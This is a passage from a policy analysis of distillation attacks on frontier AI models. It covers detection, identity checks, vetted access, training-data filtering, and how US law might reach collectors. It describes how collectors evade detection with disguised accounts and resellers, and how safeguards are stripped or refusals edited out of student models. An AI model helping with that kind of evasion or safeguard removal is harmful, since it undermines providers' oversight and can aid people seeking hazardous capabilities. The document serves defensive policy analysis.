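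Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens. These defences also affect honest customers, since some developers had to update their software and a few harmless requests get blocked. If the 0.1% limit applies to single requests, a programmer who sends 10,000 harmless ones could have up to ten blocked and still be charged for them.

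A reduction of this size would hurt a company trying to copy a frontier model's general ability. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain. But volume matters less to a developer who wants one skill, and CNAS observes that developers can target specific skills by choosing what to ask. If the 190 million exchanges also fell by 90% to 99%, which Anthropic doesn't claim, 1.9 million to 19 million would remain, enough to fill the chemistry researchers' 5,000-example dataset 380 to 3,800 times. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence of progress against large-scale copying of reasoning, but it has almost no bearing on small collections of ordinary answers.

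### Identity checks and vetted access

The campaigns relied on accounts in false names, so checking who customers are is an obvious response. C# Corner's *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation Attacks Threatening Model Security* reports that Anthropic tightened its verification for educational and research access and shares technical signs of attacks with other laboratories. There is little evidence on how many collectors such checks stop.

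The cost of identity checks to a collector depends on how many accounts the collector needs. Suppose each false identity costs $20, an invented price. The 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign that ended in June would cost $500,000. A group that wanted 5,000 answers and collected them at the same average rate per account would need five accounts and pay $100. The company might well regard $500,000 as an ordinary business expense, and the group would hardly notice $100. Identity checks may still deter the group, because people who plan a serious crime have much more to lose than a company's employees if investigators can connect their queries to their names.

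Identity checks can't stop companies from buying other people's transcripts, as SenseTime reportedly did. A verified customer can also pass on answers or share the account.

Vetted access limits sensitive capabilities, such as detailed help with virology, to customers who have shown who they are and why they need them. It also makes detection easier. Suppose that 5,000 of the million accounts have such access and that 10 of them are collectors. The detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate would find 9 collectors and flag about 50 innocent accounts. About 15% of its alarms would be right, compared with 0.9% for the whole service, and reviewing the 59 flagged accounts would take about two days.

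Requiring approval delays legitimate researchers and may shut out those without a well-known institution. Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access, and that their efforts to detect misuse have had mixed success.

Vetting users works best when the answer itself is sensitive. It would keep unapproved collectors from getting the most closely related hazardous material, but they could still collect answers about ordinary chemistry unless the provider vetted everyone who asked a chemistry question.

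### Filtering what the student knows

All of these defences depend on the frontier model's provider. Developers of open-weight models can also filter material on a dangerous subject out of their training data, as Moonshot did, in the hope that this will make their models harder to train on that subject with a frontier model's outputs. *Deep Ignorance* describes a 2025 test of this approach by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

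The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data, except for what they filtered out. They used a list of about 6,000 terms to flag documents that might concern biological risks. In the more careful version of the filter, a classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

The best filtered models did little better than random guessing on WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that someone would need before doing dangerous biological work. They showed no notable loss of other knowledge. Ordinary users therefore seem to lose little, though a biologist working near the filtered subjects would presumably find these models less useful.

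Distillation is a kind of later training, so filtering protects against it only if the effect lasts through further training. After further training on 300 million tokens of papers that experts had labelled as relevant to biological risk, the filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Training on Wikitext, a collection of general encyclopedia articles, didn't improve their scores at all. A competing safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing when it deals with a dangerous subject, failed after both kinds of training.

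A frontier model's harmless answers about a closely related field are more relevant than the encyclopedia articles used in one test and less directly hazardous than the biorisk papers used in the other. Even the papers restored only part of the missing knowledge, so harmless answers might restore less. But the form of the data may matter as much as the subject. The biorisk papers resembled the textbooks that had helped the chemistry students so little, so the test with those papers may underestimate how much knowledge a good teacher could restore with far fewer tokens.

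But if distillation mostly brings out knowledge the student already has, harmless answers would do little to improve a filtered model. Researchers could test this by training the filtered and unfiltered models on the same harmless answers from a frontier model and comparing the gains.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. EleutherAI suggests that providers of closed models could use this to their advantage by filtering dual-use knowledge out of the model, storing it in a separate database, and connecting the database only for trusted users. Anyone else who trained a model on the provider's outputs would then get less of that knowledge.

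Filtering a student model's knowledge doesn't depend on detecting the collector, so it could limit the effect of a small dataset as well as a large one. But the collector chooses the student, and strong open-weight models with unfiltered knowledge are already available and can't be recalled by their developers. Filtering would begin to constrain collectors only as those models fell behind, and only if nearly all leading open-weight developers did it.

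## What law and access rules can reach

A law can forbid a harmless-looking request because of who sends it, what they plan to do with the answer or how many similar requests they send, whereas a filter or detector has to infer from the traffic who is collecting answers and why. Courts can also punish senders whose requests passed every filter. Such rules could reach some of the collection that per-query safeguards miss, but only if somebody discovers it.

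### The position in late 2026

Providers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. These terms mostly restrain people who want to comply, as Stanford's Alpaca team did. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but by then the customer already has the outputs. The terms also generally don't bind other people who later download a model trained on those outputs.

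The US government has added little so far that binds collectors. The White House memo of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) is addressed to the heads of government departments. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it commits the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with AI companies, helping those companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. Its only promise on penalties is to "explore a range of measures". It also warns that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", in a passage quoted by ASIS International.

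A bill introduced a week earlier would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around technical, contractual, identity or geographic restrictions
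- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically prohibit training another AI model on the outputs.

Under the bill, officials could judge a campaign as a whole, inferring its purpose from the volume of queries, coordination between accounts, concentration on particular capabilities, or timing that matches another model's development.

The State Department would have 180 days to assess who has carried out such attacks, and would publish the names. The president could freeze the attackers' property in the United States. A committee would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members can receive controlled American goods only under licence. As introduced, however, the bill seems to require this vote only for attacks made after the first assessment. The committee might therefore never have to vote on the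 companies behind the campaigns reported in 2026, although the government could still act against them under other powers.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April by 43 votes to 0. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a page that tracks the bill, lists the votes of both chambers as pending. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

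The administration hasn't used its existing powers against distillation either. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it still hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

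Two newer measures are narrower in purpose. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule affects how much computing power a company can train with but doesn't restrict whose answers it may collect. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a House bill from October, would have the US standards institute NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing behind open models (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

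### Why existing law fits poorly

Sokhansanj argues that it is hard to say what a distiller has stolen, though officials and companies often call distillation theft. Copyright may protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. The outputs have no legal author unless a person contributed enough to them, so the provider can't claim them either. Training on outputs doesn't by itself use a patented method, and the frontier developers haven't claimed that it does.

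Trade-secret law is a closer fit. It protects information whose owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Developers guard their models, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The best argument for protecting those answers anyway is that a mass collector learns more from them than any ordinary customer could. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, a US appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of life insurance quotes from a website. The defendant had allegedly acquired enough of the underlying database to pose a competitive threat. The court was thus willing to consider the quotes collectively. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

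In that July 2026 analysis, Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described campaigns to get it, and Anthropic's October figures imply that some had succeeded. A provider that hides its reasoning traces and defends them has a much better claim that they are secret, but this doesn't help it protect ordinary answers.

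Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, more promising. It punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that exceeding access depends on which parts of a system someone may enter, not on why they enter them. A customer who is allowed to use a model and trains another model on its answers has therefore probably broken a contract but not violated the CFAA.

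The legal position may change once the provider cuts a collector off, because someone who returns through false accounts or misrepresented credentials is getting around a restriction on access itself. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. The comparison is closest for stolen credentials and weaker for someone who invents a name, pays for a new account and receives the same answers as any other customer. CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, and that selling them may be a crime in many countries.

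Even if intellectual property law applied, it would be an awkward tool for safety. It would let the owner of the teacher model decide who may train on its answers, but it wouldn't require the student model to refuse any request.

### Whether to act before measuring

CNAS argues for government action because a collector can spread requests over several providers, cloud companies and resellers, so that each sees only part of the campaign. Resellers may know who the customer is but have no duty to tell anyone. Companies are also unsure what they may tell one another, because American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors and the Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure of customers' records. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful, but cautious company lawyers will probably limit it until regulators confirm that it is.

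CNAS therefore wants official guidance that such sharing is allowed, followed by a shared database of hashes, or short digital fingerprints. Two companies with matching fingerprints would know they had received the same suspicious prompt without showing each other the text. Social media companies already use this method to remove terrorist content. CNAS also proposes adding foreign resellers to the Entity List if they carry distillation traffic and don't adequately check their customers. American providers would look more closely at any new reseller that resembled a listed one.

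*AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, argues that detection alone won't change much, because the companies behind the attacks knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead anyway. It recommends penalties, as well as NIST standards that set a minimum level of defence, mainly for smaller providers, cloud platforms and resellers. IAPS also suggests sanctions under a 2022 law against foreign theft of trade secrets, on the theory that a model's capabilities taken together could count as a trade secret, but it concedes that this interpretation would be novel.

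CNAS wrote in June that the Commerce Department didn't treat answering requests over the internet as supplying a controlled item. Putting a company on the Entity List, the best-known penalty, might therefore not prohibit an American provider from serving it. CNAS proposes an emergency-powers order to ban such services, and a separate law, the Remote Access Security Act, to make the power permanent.

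Sokhansanj agrees with much of the programme for detection, including an antitrust exemption for sharing threat information, but disagrees about penalties for distillation itself. Sokhansanj would act now against false identities and evasion of access limits, which are wrong however much the student model gains. Meanwhile, Sokhansanj proposes a CAISI study to measure whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it transfers or strips safeguards, whether open-weight models already offer the same help, and which kinds of access matter most. If the study found a serious risk, stronger measures could follow. Officials would then avoid basing permanent restrictions on claims from the companies that those restrictions would benefit.

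CNAS replies that policymakers can't wait for complete information, because each distilled generation makes lasting gains. The chemistry experiment provides some of the missing evidence on dangerous capability, but it doesn't include a comparison with a strong open-weight teacher. That comparison is needed to tell how much any restriction on frontier models can improve safety. H.R. 8283 wouldn't fill this gap, because it calls for an assessment of who attacked, how and with what consequences, but not for a controlled comparison.

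Defenders of open models object to treating distillation as suspect, because it is an ordinary technique. Even Kratsios, who signed the White House memo, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. Frontier developers trained their own models on other people's writing, open-source software and published research. Sokhansanj argues that if they also gained broad rights to stop others from learning from their models' outputs, AI would become concentrated in the few companies with the most computing power and user data. Such rights would also hinder safety research, since researchers have measured the risks of distillation by distilling models.

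H.R. 8283 exempts training that the model's owner permits, which leaves the decision to the owner. The bill also counts any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack as an "entity of concern", whatever country they are in. A Canadian university that repeated the chemistry experiment without permission could qualify if the provider's terms prohibited training other models. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics want a narrower definition that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list.

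### Two test cases

Suppose a foreign company collects millions of answers through thousands of disguised accounts. Suppose also that a small group opens one paid account in a member's real name and asks 5,000 harmless chemistry questions, intending to train a model that refuses nothing.

| Rule | Company with disguised accounts | Group with one paid account |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Broken; the provider can close the accounts it finds | Possibly broken, but nothing prompts the provider to check |
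| CFAA | Possible, especially with stolen credentials or after a ban | Very unlikely |
| Trade-secret law | Arguable for hidden reasoning, weak for ordinary answers | Very unlikely |
| H.R. 8283, as introduced | Covered | Covered only if the group is foreign and the terms forbid training other models |
| Shared warnings | Useful, because several providers may see related traffic | Almost nothing to share |
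| Duties on resellers and cloud companies | Useful if the accounts pass through them | No effect on a genuine account |
| November chip rule | May limit training | No practical effect |

The law gives officials several ways to act against the company, whose conduct meets more than one of the bill's tests. The pattern that reveals the company's purpose also helps investigators find the accounts. Whether a penalty would change its behaviour depends on how much it needs American suppliers, customers or banks. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions would work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation.

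Even a successful case against the company would be about how it got the answers. H.R. 8283, as introduced, contains no test of whether the student model refuses dangerous requests. The bill wouldn't cover a customer who had permission to distil and then removed the student's refusals, or someone who edited the refusals out of an existing open-weight model, which is how most uncensored models now seem to be made.

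The small group is much harder to reach. It is using access it paid for, so after *Van Buren* its hidden purpose probably doesn't make the access a crime. The bill doesn't apply if the group's members are American. If they are foreign, the wording of the terms matters, because a ban on training *competing* models may not cover a private model that nobody sells. The group's focus on chemistry would be only weak evidence of its purpose.

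Laws against chemical weapons cover what the group ultimately intends, and they may deter some people. But they won't deter a group that expects not to be caught, and prosecution after an attack comes too late to protect the victims. The critics' narrower definition would exclude the group from H.R. 8283 because it committed no account fraud. However, the bill would rarely catch such a group anyway, so narrowing it would give up little protection and benefit foreign researchers considerably.

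The group may not need to collect anything if the company publishes its student model. According to research cited by Just Security, controls on named companies can't easily reach this kind of spread. H.R. 8283 covers only closed teacher models, so training on the published student wouldn't count as an attack under the bill, and sanctions can't recall copies already downloaded. To keep such a model from small groups, the government or the providers would have to stop or slow the company before it published.

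There is slight evidence that restricting access can slow a company. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Providers introduced those safeguards themselves, not because of any law. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three to four times its size.
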